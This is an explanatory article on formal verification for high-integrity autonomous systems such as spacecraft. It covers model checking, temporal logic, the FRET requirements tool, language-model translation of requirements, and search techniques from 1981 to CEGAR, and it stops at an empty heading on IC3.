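# Formal verification of autonomous systems in high-integrity settings, from early model checking to space-mission agents

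## What formal verification is and why spacecraft need it

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to show that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated requirement. It is one of the formal methods, a family of techniques for specifying, developing and analysing hardware and software. According to *Formal Methods in Industry* (Rozier, Sampaio and colleagues, 2024), industry now applies these methods widely, from the first requirements to the monitoring of systems in service.

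The case for formal verification is strongest for high-integrity systems. These are systems whose failure could kill people or lose a mission, so their owners demand strong evidence before using them. Butler and Johnson put civil airliner software in this class in *Formal Methods for Life-Critical Software*. Most spacecraft carry no people, but a failure can still end a mission, interrupt communications or navigation on the ground, or scatter collision debris into the paths of other satellites (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*).

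An autonomous system receives a goal and works out for itself how to reach it. This is roughly the definition in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), which separates autonomy from automation. A robot on an assembly line may run all day without help, but it is only automated, because its designers control its surroundings so strictly that they can predict every decision. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) also separates autonomy from artificial intelligence, which an autonomous system may or may not use. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) instead makes artificial intelligence part of the definition. NASA's broader usage suits verification better, because much of the difficulty comes from unsupervised decisions, whatever technique produces them.

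### Testing, simulation and formal verification

Engineers usually test software with a harness that feeds it a scripted sequence of inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Each script covers one scenario. By NASA's definition, a test yields information at discrete points under controlled conditions. The evidence comes from the real product or a prototype, but it covers only the scenarios that engineers ran.

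A simulation runs a model instead of the product, so it is easy to repeat and a crash does no damage. In practice, simulation and testing the product overlap. Hobbs and colleagues describe a progression of increasingly realistic stages. The control software first runs against textbook equations of motion, then against a digital twin (a detailed simulation of one particular machine), then on the flight processor with a simulator attached, and later with real sensors and actuators in the loop. At every stage, each run still covers only one situation, picked by an engineer or at random.

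Formal verification avoids that restriction by analysing a mathematically precise description of the system. The result covers every behaviour the description allows, including those nobody thought to try.

### Two tasks and one power line

Suppose a small spacecraft has a heater and a radio on the same power line, which can feed only one of them at a time. A separate software task runs each device. Each task checks that the other device is off, switches its own device on, and later switches it off. At any moment a task is idle, cleared (it has found the line free but has not yet switched its device on), or on.

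A state is a snapshot of everything the model includes, here the positions of the two tasks. A transition is a single step by one task. Each task has three possible positions, so there are nine states, and the spacecraft can reach all of them from state 1.

| State | Heater task | Radio task | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | idle | idle | 2, 3 |
| 2 | cleared | idle | 4, 5 |
| 3 | idle | cleared | 4, 6 |
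| 4 | cleared | cleared | 7, 8 |
| 5 | on | idle | 1 |
| 6 | idle | on | 1 |
| 7 | on | cleared | 3, 9 |
| 8 | cleared | on | 2, 9 |
| 9 | on | on | 5, 6 |

This table lists every state the model can reach. The heater and the radio must never be on together, so state 9 must never occur. The design violates this requirement in the run 1, 2, 4, 7, 9. The heater task checks the line and finds it free. Before the heater switches on, the radio task also checks the line and finds it free. The heater then switches on, and the radio switches on after it.

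Such a run is called a counterexample. A model checker, a program that searches the state space automatically, prints the run step by step so that the engineer can find the fault, which here is the gap between checking and switching on. If that gap lasts a few microseconds, a thousand laboratory tests might pass without hitting it.

One fix is to make checking the line and claiming it a single indivisible step, so that a task can leave the idle state only while the other is idle. States 4, 7, 8 and 9 are then unreachable, and the requirement holds.

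"Never both on" is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both formally, treating a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run in P. For example, once both devices have been on together, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run in P. "The radio eventually gets its turn" is a liveness property because, however long the radio has waited, it could still get its turn.

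High-integrity systems need both safety and liveness properties. Lamport observes in *Session 9 Liveness* that an algorithm trivially satisfies mutual exclusion if no process ever uses the shared resource. Similarly, a spacecraft that never switches on its heater or its radio will never overload the line. The engineer therefore adds a liveness property, for instance that the radio eventually goes on. The repaired design violates this property because the heater task can cycle through states 1, 2 and 5 forever while the radio task stays idle. This time the counterexample is a loop, since no finite wait could prove that the radio never goes on.

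In another repair, each task raises a flag when it needs the line, then waits until the other task's flag is down before switching on its device. The two devices still never run together, but if both tasks raise their flags before either switches on its device, each waits forever for the other, a condition called deadlock.

### Searching and proving

A model checker starts from the initial state, applies every possible transition, records the states it has visited, and stops when it finds a violation or runs out of new states. The technique dates from 1981 and needs no human guidance once it has a model and a requirement.

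The alternative is to write a proof, either by hand or with a theorem prover, a program that helps a person build it. In the repaired power line, both tasks start idle, and a task may leave idle only when the other is idle. At most one task is therefore ever away from idle, so the two devices can never be on together. Alpern and Schneider call this an invariance argument, and proofs of safety properties rest on it. The argument doesn't depend on the number of tasks. It also covers fifty if each task may leave idle only when all the others are idle.

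A model checker would have to search the version with fifty tasks separately, because a result for two tasks might not hold for fifty. Pecheur (2000) warned in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that a property which holds for four components may fail for five. He also judged that theorem provers, though general, took so much effort and skill that only experts could use them, and only on small designs. Model checking was automatic and much easier to fit into software development, but someone still had to build a model small enough to search.

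Whichever method engineers use, the result applies only to the model. If the model leaves out a relay that can stick closed, the real heater and radio can still run together even though the proof is valid. *Quest for correctness*, a set of lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, describes such verification as "only as good as the model of the system". A counterexample is easier to check against reality, because engineers can trace its steps back to the design and see whether the fault is in the design or the model.

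### Why autonomy makes verification harder

In a conventional mission, the flight software consists mostly of fixed sequences that operators on the ground start by command, so testers can attach a test harness to the command channel and run the sequences one by one. When something unexpected happens, experts on the ground choose the response. An autonomous spacecraft needs onboard software that can respond to whatever combination of events occurs.

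Existing test practice is poorly suited to software that makes decisions. Hobbs and colleagues write that traditional spacecraft checks concentrate on whether code executes correctly on the flight hardware, often using pre-recorded data. Recorded sensor readings stay the same whatever the software does, so they can't show the consequences of a bad decision. Testing decisions requires a closed loop, in which each action changes what the software observes next.

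Distance is a major reason for spacecraft to make decisions on board. A signal can take 20 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars. Voyager 1 stopped sending science and engineering data four days before 18 November 2026, when it became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth. Its project manager, Suzanne Dodd, explained in *Voyager 1 team, unbowed by communications glitch, celebrates epic 1-light-day distance milestone* (2026) that a signal needs 24 hours each way, so diagnosing anything takes two days. Voyager can wait because it is still pointing at Earth and sending a strong carrier signal, but a probe passing a moon at speed has no time to wait for help from Earth. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap for missions to the outer Solar System, similarly contrasts a rover, whose operators can try out new abilities gradually, with a flyby, where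 the behaviour must be correct the first time.

Signal delay prevents people on the ground from catching remaining errors in time, although it does not in itself make errors harder to find. A backup computer is a poor substitute for those people. Hardware wears out or suffers damage, so a spare part often survives when the original fails, but programs fail almost entirely because of design errors, which a second copy shares. Pecheur makes an exception for a backup with a different software design, as on the Space Shuttle.

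The order of events, however, does make errors harder to find. An autonomous spacecraft runs several tasks at once, and the order of their steps depends on the scheduler and on when readings arrive. In the faulty power-line design, each task takes two steps to get from idle to on, and the four steps can interleave in six ways. If neither device switches off in the meantime, four of the six end in an overload. In the other two, the second task finds the line busy. A tester can't control which order occurs by repeating the same inputs, so software that passes a test may still fail in the same scenario. NASA saw this in May 1999, when Remote Agent, an AI controller that had undergone a year of extensive testing, deadlocked within hours of taking charge of the Deep Space One probe.

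The number of possible situations also makes spacecraft hard to test. Twenty tasks with three positions each have about 3.5 billion combined states, not counting sensor readings, battery charge or broken parts. The right response may also depend on what happened earlier in the mission. Ono and colleagues consider exhaustive testing of adaptive spacecraft infeasible, and add that the fault responses of earlier planetary missions were already too varied to test completely. Engineers tested representative and extreme cases, and drew confidence from those without claiming to have covered everything. Model checkers are also limited by this exponential growth, called state explosion, but they can cover many more situations than a list of test scenarios because they work on a simplified model and visit each state once.

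Designers cannot list or model features of the environment that they did not anticipate, which Leahy and colleagues call "unknown unknowns". Physical trials reveal some of them. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a robotic arm for capturing space debris, whose requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation but conflicted with the limits of the actual hardware. However, software without a track record has few chances to be tested in space. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap", in which operators do not trust autonomous systems because the systems have had too little testing, and give them few opportunities for testing because they do not trust them. Farrell and colleagues consider the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved problem.

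### Meeting the requirement and choosing the right one

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that it does what its users need in the place where they will use it. In NASA's summary, verification proves whether "the product was done right" and validation whether "the right product was done".

A system can pass verification and still fail validation. The repaired power-line software provably keeps the heater and the radio apart. But if the mission needed the heater to give way whenever a ground station came into view, and nobody wrote that down, the spacecraft would miss its contact even though the proof was sound. NASA's guidance describes this as a familiar problem that can lead to extensive rework and sometimes cancellation. It recommends working with users early to establish how people will actually operate the system. Pecheur counts any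 evaluation by machine as verification and reserves validation for people, who compare the specification with what they had in mind.

Ono and colleagues argue that validation matters more than verification for adaptive spacecraft, because behaviour arises from interactions among subsystems and the goals themselves may change during the mission. They compare it with approving pilots, who demonstrate acceptable behaviour within set bounds without facing every possible situation. This is a good reason not to expect a complete list of requirements before launch, but a weaker reason to omit the requirements that engineers can already write. However a probe adapts on its way to Neptune, it must not have two devices on at once if their shared power line can supply only one. The bounds within which it may adapt must also be stated precisely.

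## Writing requirements that a machine can check

A model checker needs requirements written as formulas rather than in English. These formulas are built from propositions, which are statements that are either true or false in each state. For example, "the heater and the radio must never be on together" becomes `G not (heater and radio)`. Here `heater` is true in states where the heater is on, `radio` is true in states where the radio is on, and `G` means "now and in every later state".

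Operators such as G belong to temporal logic, which Pnueli (1977) adapted from the logic of tense and applied to programs in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Most earlier proofs had treated a program as a calculation, which is correct if it stops with the right output. That definition does not suit operating systems or spacecraft controllers, which are meant to keep running. Pnueli concentrated on statements that something holds throughout a run, and on statements that one situation eventually follows another, as when a system grants every request. He did not address whether the grant takes 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds.

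### Linear and branching time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has four main operators.

| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `X p` | p holds in the next state | `X radio`: the radio is on after one more step |
| `F p` | p holds now or in some later state | `F radio`: the radio eventually goes on |
| `G p` | p holds now and in every later state | `G not heater`: the heater never goes on |
| `p U q` | q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that | `(not heater) U radio`: the radio goes on, and the heater stays off until then |

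Engineers combine these with "and", "or", "not" and an arrow. The formula `p → q` means "if p, then q", and it is false only when p holds and q does not. For example, `G (waiting → F radio)` requires that whenever the radio is waiting, it eventually turns on.

An LTL formula describes a single run, and a system satisfies it if all its runs do. Computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, treats the future as a tree that branches wherever more than one step is possible. Each temporal operator comes with an A, for "on every branch from here", or an E, for "on at least one branch from here". For example, `AG EF nominal` means that from every state the spacecraft can reach, some branch leads back to normal operation. Tripakis (2019) phrases a property of this kind as "it is possible to recover from any fault" in *Formal Specification*.

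LTL cannot express `AG EF nominal`, the requirement that a return to nominal operation always be possible. A spacecraft that can either stay faulty or recover after a fault satisfies this property. If the recovery step is removed, every remaining run was already possible before. As Kfoury (2018) points out in *Model-Checking*, an LTL formula that is true of a system stays true when some of its runs are removed. Any LTL formula that is true of the first spacecraft is therefore also true of the second, even though the second can never recover.

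CTL also cannot express some properties. For example, the LTL formula `F G pointed` requires an antenna to eventually point at Earth and stay pointed there, and no CTL formula is equivalent to it. The obvious candidate, `AF AG pointed`, requires every run to reach a state from which all branches stay pointed. Consider a probe that starts out pointed at Earth and may turn away once, at any time, but must then return for good. Every run eventually stays pointed, so the LTL formula holds. But in the run where the probe never turns away, it could still do so at any moment, so the run never reaches the required state and the CTL formula fails.

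The time needed to check a formula grows in proportion to its length in CTL but exponentially in LTL. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi calls this advantage of CTL "perhaps illusory", because many verification tasks are no harder, and often easier, with linear-time logics such as LTL.

### A rover plan with time limits

Metric temporal logic adds time limits to Pnueli's temporal logic. `F[0,10] p` means that p holds at some moment between 0 and 10 seconds from now.

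Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, give a two-task plan for K9, a NASA prototype rover on which they compared verification tools. The second drive must start within 10 seconds after the first ends, even if the first has failed. The second drive must then either succeed between 1 and 30 seconds after it starts, or fail. In the notation used here, their two formulas are:

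```
P1:  G (end1 → F[0,10] start2)
P2:  G (start2 → (F[1,30] success2 or F fail2))
```

Here are three possible runs, with times in seconds from the start of the plan.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drive ends | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Second drive starts | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Second drive succeeds | 41 | 50 | never |
| Second drive fails | never | never | never |
| P1 | holds | broken | holds |
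| P2 | holds | holds | broken |

Run B breaks P1 as soon as second 24 has passed without a start. In run C the second drive hangs. This breaks P2, but an observer could never be certain of that, because P2 sets no deadline for the failure report, which might still arrive. Replacing `F fail2` with `F[0,30] fail2` would make the violation visible after second 48. It would also require the rover to give up on an unfinished drive after 30 seconds.

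### FRET, a restricted English

Few engineers write such formulas fluently. NASA's Ames Research Center therefore developed the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which accepts requirements in a restricted English, FRETISH, and translates them into temporal logic. A sentence has up to seven fields, as Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, explain with a requirement for detecting obstructions on a runway:

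| Field | Compulsory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | no | in auto_takeoff mode |
| Condition | no | whenever incursion |
| Component | yes | SensorSelection |
| Shall | yes | shall |
| Probability | no | with probability > 0.99 |
| Timing | no | at the next timepoint |
| Response | yes | satisfy incursionDetected |

FRET applies a requirement to the whole run if no scope is given, and assumes "eventually" if no timing is given. An engineer who writes only that a robot shall stop has therefore set no deadline for stopping.

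The first rover requirement becomes "Upon end1 Rover shall within 10 seconds satisfy start2". For sentences of this form, FRET produces a formula with two parts:

```
G ((not end1 and X end1) → X F[0,10] start2)
and (end1 → F[0,10] start2)
```

The first part applies when `end1` changes from false to true, and the second applies when it is true from the start. This differs from P1 if the software implements `end1` as a flag that stays true after the first drive. P1 would then require the second drive to start again every 10 seconds, forever. FRET expresses P1's reading with "whenever" instead of "upon".

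FRET cannot express P2 directly, because it accepts only time windows that begin at zero. If the model's clock ticks once a second, two sentences can replace P2: upon `start2`, the rover shall immediately satisfy "not success2", and within 30 seconds it shall satisfy "success2 or fail2". This version is stricter than P2, since it also sets a deadline for failure. Mavridou and colleagues could express in FRET 334 of the 391 requirements they collected from publications, a benchmark and an aviation company. Most of the others needed time windows or nested operators that FRET lacks.

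Even specialists make mistakes in such formulas. Mavridou and colleagues tested their translation on more than 7,000 randomly generated models and found an error in an early version. If a requirement applied only in one mode of operation and that mode never ended, the formula imposed nothing. FRET also helps users catch misunderstandings with a simulator and diagrams of what a sentence means, as *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes.

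Much of the work of formalising requirements is deciding what the English means. In *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues translated 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five clock ticks in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. A specialist supplied these numbers from laboratory experience, in about ten hours of discussion over ten weeks, so they are precise enough for a machine but still reflect one person's judgement. The 146 requirements yielded 117 distinct formulas, partly because separate hazards sometimes called for the same response. In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), an industrial partner on an aircraft engine controller valued FRET because "it forces you to think about the actual meaning".

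### How requirements go wrong

*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), a review of four projects, describes knowing which properties to specify as one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods. Model checkers often give no warning when a requirement contains a mistake.

**The condition never occurs.** If the first drive never ends, P1 holds vacuously in every run. The model checker reports success and gives no counterexample to alert the engineer. The engineer can catch this by also checking the formula `G not end1`, "the first drive never ends", which should fail. The counterexample is then a run in which the drive ends, so P1's condition occurs at least once. Probabilities can hide the same fault. If "if A, then B" must hold with probability 0.9, and A occurs in only one run in twenty, the system passes even if B never follows. FRET avoids this by attaching the probability to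 the response alone.

Two of the dressing robot's requirements conflict when a spoken command is both ambiguous and incomplete. One requires the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever there is ambiguity or risk. The other requires it to use several channels, such as speech and gesture, before confirming an incomplete spoken command. FRET's realisability check found this conflict by searching for any implementation that could satisfy all the requirements whatever inputs arrive. A model checker would have rejected each design without showing that the requirements were at fault. The realisability check also found that requirements in four of the six categories could fail at the first moment, because nobody had specified the robot's starting state. However, it ignores probabilities and ran out of time on some groups of requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a rewording to remove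 the conflict, but do not report whether the revised set passes the check.

If the requirements omit a hazard, no check fails, because no formula covers it. Suppose the rover starts its second drive while the first is still under way, then starts it again at the proper time. P1 and P2 can both hold. Engineers find such gaps by going through the hazards systematically. For the dressing robot, analysts considered what would happen if each robot action were omitted, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. Asking what happens if the rover's second drive starts early reveals the missing requirement, `(not start2) U end1`. This formula also rules out the vacuous case, since U requires the first drive to end. Translating requirements into formulas can also lose a requirement. Chakraborty and colleagues found that "listen for the user while giving audio feedback" and "stop the audio when the user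 speaks" had been translated into the same formula, which covered only the second.

**The assumed environment is easier than the real one.** Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between a model of the environment and the real world the "reality gap". Assumptions usually appear on the left of an arrow, as in `assumption → requirement`. When the real world breaks the assumption, the formula is true whether or not the system meets the requirement. Some assumptions are easy to overlook. In FRET, "immediately" means at the same tick of the model's clock, whereas a real robot arm takes time to stop.

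*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of aircraft software that picks the middle of three sensor readings by taking the one closest to their average. This always works in exact arithmetic, so a verification tool that assumed exact arithmetic found no fault. But the computer rounds its results, and if one reading is extremely large, rounding can remove the other two from the sum. The software can then pick the smallest reading instead of the middle one. A tool that modelled the rounding found the error. Without a more realistic model, engineers would find this kind of flaw only in testing or in service.

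### Translating requirements with language models

Because the translation takes so much skill, researchers have tried using large language models to do it. These do well on short, regular sentences. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) presents Req2LTL, a system whose formulas exactly matched the reference in 94.5 to 96.7 per cent of cases on three academic benchmarks. Earlier tools scored about 90 to 96 per cent.

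Requirements from real projects are harder to translate. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) took 15 of them from published specifications and had six language models from 2025 translate each one five times. Success on a single attempt ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. Depending on the model, at least one of the five attempts was right for 87 to 93 per cent of the requirements. Someone still has to identify a correct translation among the five.

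Only two of the 450 formulas had faulty syntax, so a tool that checks only syntax would miss most of the errors. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases), followed by badly defined propositions (29), formulas that could be true even when the system broke the requirement (23), and missing temporal operators (18). One requirement allowed manual override except under two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. Only 17 per cent of attempts formalised it correctly. A typical wrong answer meant "if automatic control is selected and neither condition is active, override is permitted". During EMCON the "if" part is false, so the formula is true even if the system permits the override that the requirement forbids.

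Wang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write checks for nine aerospace programs from Lockheed Martin, as assertions in the program code instead of formulas in temporal logic. Of the 58 checks, 46 (79 per cent) were logically equivalent to those that specialists had written by hand. Some of the other 12 were not the model's fault, because the specialists had been unable to express those requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL). In one case, the specialists had assumed that the aircraft's weight was above zero, which the requirements document never stated, and the model had not. The specialists had also connected one of their checks to the wrong value, a mistake that the automated method avoided.

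Agreement between repeated attempts is a poor test of whether a translation is correct. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model on the first attempt but also the least consistent, often because it wrote the same meaning in different ways. Mavridou and colleagues report that in one of their projects, translating English into FRETISH first gave more accurate results than translating directly into temporal logic. The engineer can also read the FRETISH sentence before relying on the formula, and can then test the formula on a few short runs, some that should pass and some that should fail. For the override requirement, a single run with the override permitted during EMCON would have exposed the mistake.

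## How model checking has searched ever larger systems since 1981

State explosion soon makes a simple search impractical. Ten tasks with 20 possible positions each have 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, combinations. A program that examined a million states a second would take about four months to visit them all, and recording them at 50 bits each would fill 64 terabytes. An eleventh task would raise the time to more than six years. The design may rule out many of the combinations, as the repaired power line does, but a checker that examines states one by one can establish this only by searching. Most advances since 1981 have been ways to handle many states at once or to show that some can be skipped.

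### Labelling the states

Clarke and Emerson published the first model-checking algorithm alongside CTL in 1981. Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently arrived at the same idea in Grenoble and presented their system, CESAR, in 1982. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for founding the field.

Before model checking, verifying a concurrent program meant constructing a proof, usually by hand. In their 1986 journal paper *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla argued that systems with finitely many states did not need such a proof, because a program can evaluate the specification, a temporal logic formula, directly on the graph of states. Their algorithm works from the shortest parts of the formula up to the whole. At each stage, it uses the labels from earlier stages to label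 every state with the parts that are true there.

For the faulty power-line design, which has nine states, the formula `AG (cleared → AF heater)` requires that once the heater task is cleared, the heater eventually goes on, whichever branch the system follows.

1. Label states 2, 4 and 8 with `cleared`, and states 5, 7 and 9 with `heater`.
2. Label states 5, 7 and 9 with `AF heater` as well. Then look for any other state whose next states all have this label, add the label there, and repeat until nothing changes. In this design no other state qualifies. State 2 can lead to 4, state 4 can lead to 8, and state 8 can lead back to 2.
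3. Label a state with `cleared → AF heater` unless it has the label `cleared` and lacks `AF heater`. States 2, 4 and 8 fail.
4. Withhold the label for the whole formula from every state that can reach 2, 4 or 8. State 1 leads to state 2, so the formula is false at the start.

The counterexample is the loop 2, 4, 8, in which the radio goes on and off forever while the heater task never takes its next step. In the repaired design, state 2 leads only to state 5, so state 2 receives the label `AF heater` and the formula holds in every state.

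A real scheduler would eventually give the heater task a turn. CTL cannot express this assumption, so Clarke and colleagues redefined A and E to cover only fair runs, in which chosen conditions recur forever. If the engineer requires the heater task to be outside the `cleared` position infinitely often, the loop is excluded and the faulty design satisfies the formula, although it still violates the separate requirement not to overload the line.

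The running time is proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the total number of states and transitions. The formula above has five parts and the graph has nine states and 16 transitions, which gives 5 × 25 = 125 units of work. If the algorithm reports no error, it has proved that the model satisfies the formula, because it has labelled every state. The difficulty is the size of the graph. The 1986 program checked several hundred states in seconds, and its inventors recommended it for systems with no more than a few thousand states.

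### Spin and the search for a bad run

An LTL formula describes whole runs, so labels on single states are not enough to check it. In 1986 Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper proposed searching for a run that violates the formula. Their method translates the formula's negation into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that reads an infinite run and accepts it if the machine passes through a marked state infinitely often. The model checker then steps the design and the automaton together, looking for a reachable loop through a marked state. Any such loop gives a run of the design that violates the formula. If there is none, the formula holds in every run.

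The negation of `F radio` is "the radio never goes on". Its automaton needs only one state, which is marked, and it can continue only while the radio is off. When the checker steps this automaton together with the repaired power line, the two can cycle through states 1, 2 and 5 forever, so the checker reports that loop.

Spin, which Gerard Holzmann developed at Bell Labs, works this way. An engineer describes the tasks in a language called Promela, and Spin generates the combined states as it searches, so it can report an error before building the whole graph. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, but most formulas are short, and Spin more often runs out of memory for the states it has visited. To save memory, it can record each state as only a few bits, at positions calculated from the state's contents. Two states may then share the same bits, in which case Spin skips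 whichever comes later. Finding no error in this mode is therefore not a proof, as it would be after a completed search that stored the states in full.

Spin also uses partial-order reduction, which avoids exploring different orders of steps that have no effect on each other. If ten tasks each take one such step, they can do so in 3,628,800 orders, which pass through a total of 1,024 states and all end in the same one. A checker that follows only one order visits 11 states. The result is still a proof if the requirement does not depend on the states in between or use the operator X, and the checker does not postpone any task forever.

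The saving disappears when tasks interfere. With the faulty power line, switching on the heater changes what the radio task finds when it checks the line, so the checker has to try both orders. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) point out in *Symbolic Model Checking* that the method also addresses only the interleaving of steps. It does not help with a circuit whose parts all change state together at each tick of a clock.

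### Formulas that stand for many states

A checker can also store a set of states as a formula that is true in exactly those states. In the power-line example, `not (heater and radio)` stands for eight of the nine states. If the spacecraft had another hundred independent switches, the same short formula would stand for about 10³¹ states.

To search with formulas, a program has to combine and compare them quickly. In 1986 Randal Bryant showed how to do this with binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is a graph that tests one true-or-false variable after another, always in the same order, and ends at "true" or "false". It stores identical parts only once. For a fixed order of variables, each set of states has exactly one BDD, so a program can immediately check whether two sets are equal.

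The search begins with the BDD for the starting states. One operation adds every state that is one step further away, however many there are, and the checker repeats this until the BDD stops changing. The BDD then represents all reachable states, so a search that finishes without finding an error proves that no reachable state contains one.

In *Symbolic model checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990) reported that the technique had handled systems with more than 10²⁰ states. In a later journal paper, they tested it on pipelined processor circuits, which begin one instruction before finishing the last. A pipeline with 12-bit registers had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. Checking one of the eight-bit versions took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time. The binary decision diagram (BDD) for the circuit's transitions grew in proportion to the number of bits instead of exponentially,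 because the circuit treats each bit in much the same way. Kenneth McMillan built the technique into a tool called SMV. Further refinements, later available in its successor NuSMV, raised the number of states that could be checked beyond 10¹²⁰.

These figures are a poor guide to how well the technique will work on another design. Burch and colleagues describe its value as heuristic, since the worst case is as bad as before. The size of a BDD depends heavily on the order of its variables. For example, a BDD can represent the statement that, among 20 pairs of switches, both switches in at least one pair are on. It has 42 nodes if the order keeps each pair together, but about two million if all the first switches come before all the second ones. No order works well for multiplication circuits. When a BDD outgrows the computer's memory, the checker stops without an answer.

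### A bus standard, a collision warning and a driverless train

In 1992 Clarke and his students at Carnegie Mellon University used SMV to check the cache protocol of Futurebus+, an IEEE standard for connecting processors. Each processor keeps its own copies of parts of the memory, and the protocol has to stop any processor from using an out-of-date copy. The designers had been working on the protocol since 1988 and had validated it only informally. Clarke's group found several errors the designers had missed. It was the first time an automatic verification tool had been used to find errors in an IEEE standard.

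Software specifications were harder to check, because they tend to contain more arithmetic and less of the regular structure that keeps BDDs small. In 1996, Richard Anderson, Paul Beame and colleagues at the University of Washington tried SMV on part of a draft specification of TCAS II, the airborne system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They found overlapping rules that prescribed two different results for the same inputs, so two teams of programmers could have followed the specification and written programs that behaved differently. The group left out parts that multiply one changing quantity by another, because BDDs grow too large when they represent multiplication, as they do for multiplication circuits. Their check therefore covered much of the decision logic but not all of the calculations it depends on.

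The best-known early success on the railways used proof rather than model checking. Matra Transport used the B method to develop the safety software for Line 14 of the Paris Métro, a driverless line that opened in 1998. In this method, engineers write a mathematical specification, turn it into a program through a series of more detailed versions, and prove that each version correctly implements the one before. The project involved about 27,800 proofs and produced about 86,000 lines of Ada. A theorem prover found many of the proofs automatically, and engineers guided it through the rest. Matra's engineers reported that later testing found no bugs in the proved software. State explosion is hardly a problem for this kind of proof, which doesn't require listing the states, but few companies would have paid for so much expert work.

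Symbolic model checking took less effort to use where the logic suited it. Rockwell Collins applied NuSMV to the software that decides which information appears on which cockpit display, including after a display fails. Its engineers divided the software into five components, the largest of which had 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states. They checked 563 properties and corrected 98 errors in early versions of the design. By the end of the project, the developers were running the checks themselves after every change. BDDs worked for the display software because it consisted of yes-or-no values and short lists of modes, but they were no use when the company turned to flight-control software full of floating-point arithmetic. The engineers replaced the floating-point numbers with less precise integers and used a different kind of solver. This exposed five design errors, but because of the lost precision,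 finding no errors would not have proved the design correct.

### Searching a fixed number of steps

A SAT solver is a program that takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or reports that there are none. These solvers improved greatly during the 1990s. In 1999 Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Clarke and Yunshan Zhu put them to work in bounded model checking, which looks for errors within a fixed number of steps, k. The checker writes one formula for the whole run:

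```
start(s0) and step(s0,s1) and step(s1,s2) and ... and step(s(k-1),sk)
and (bad(s0) or bad(s1) or ... or bad(sk))
```

Here `s0` to `sk` are the successive states. Any solution is a counterexample that lists these states in order. The checker stores neither a list of visited states nor a BDD, so it can handle many designs whose BDDs would not fit in memory. It is particularly good at finding shallow errors, and the Rockwell Collins engineers found that very few counterexamples in their production models were longer than a few steps.

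With k = 3, the faulty power line passes. With k = 4, the solver finds the run 1, 2, 4, 7, 9. "No error found" means only that there is no error within k steps. It is a proof if every reachable state can be reached within k steps. Two steps are enough for the repaired power line, but the number needed for a large design is usually unknown and may be enormous. In 2000, Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck proposed k-induction, which can give a proof without searching that many steps. It also tries to show that k good states in a row can never lead to a bad one. When this succeeds, the result covers runs of any length. It can fail on a correct design because the solver may use a sequence of good states that the system never reaches.

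### Adding only the detail that matters

Engineers had long simplified models by hand, which risked removing something important. In 2000 Clarke, Orna Grumberg and colleagues automated this simplification with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR).

Suppose the radio switches on only if the battery charge is at least 20 per cent, and the requirement is that it never switches on below 10 per cent. Recording the charge in whole per cent could multiply the number of states by 101. CEGAR might start by leaving the charge out. The simplified model then lets the radio switch on at any time, and the checker reports a run in which it does so at 5 per cent. The tool tries to replay this run on the detailed model and fails, because there the radio cannot switch on at that charge, so the counterexample is spurious. The tool uses the failure to identify the missing fact, which is whether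 the charge is at least 20 per cent, and adds it to the model. That fact has two possible values instead of 101, and it is enough to prove the requirement. Tools for program code, including flight code, often build their abstractions from such facts, called predicates.

The abstract model allows every run that the detailed model does, and more. If no run of the abstract model breaks a safety property, no run of the detailed model can, so finding no error proves that the property holds. The method fails when it needs too many facts, and on programs with unlimited numbers or data it may keep adding facts forever.

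### IC3 and invariants

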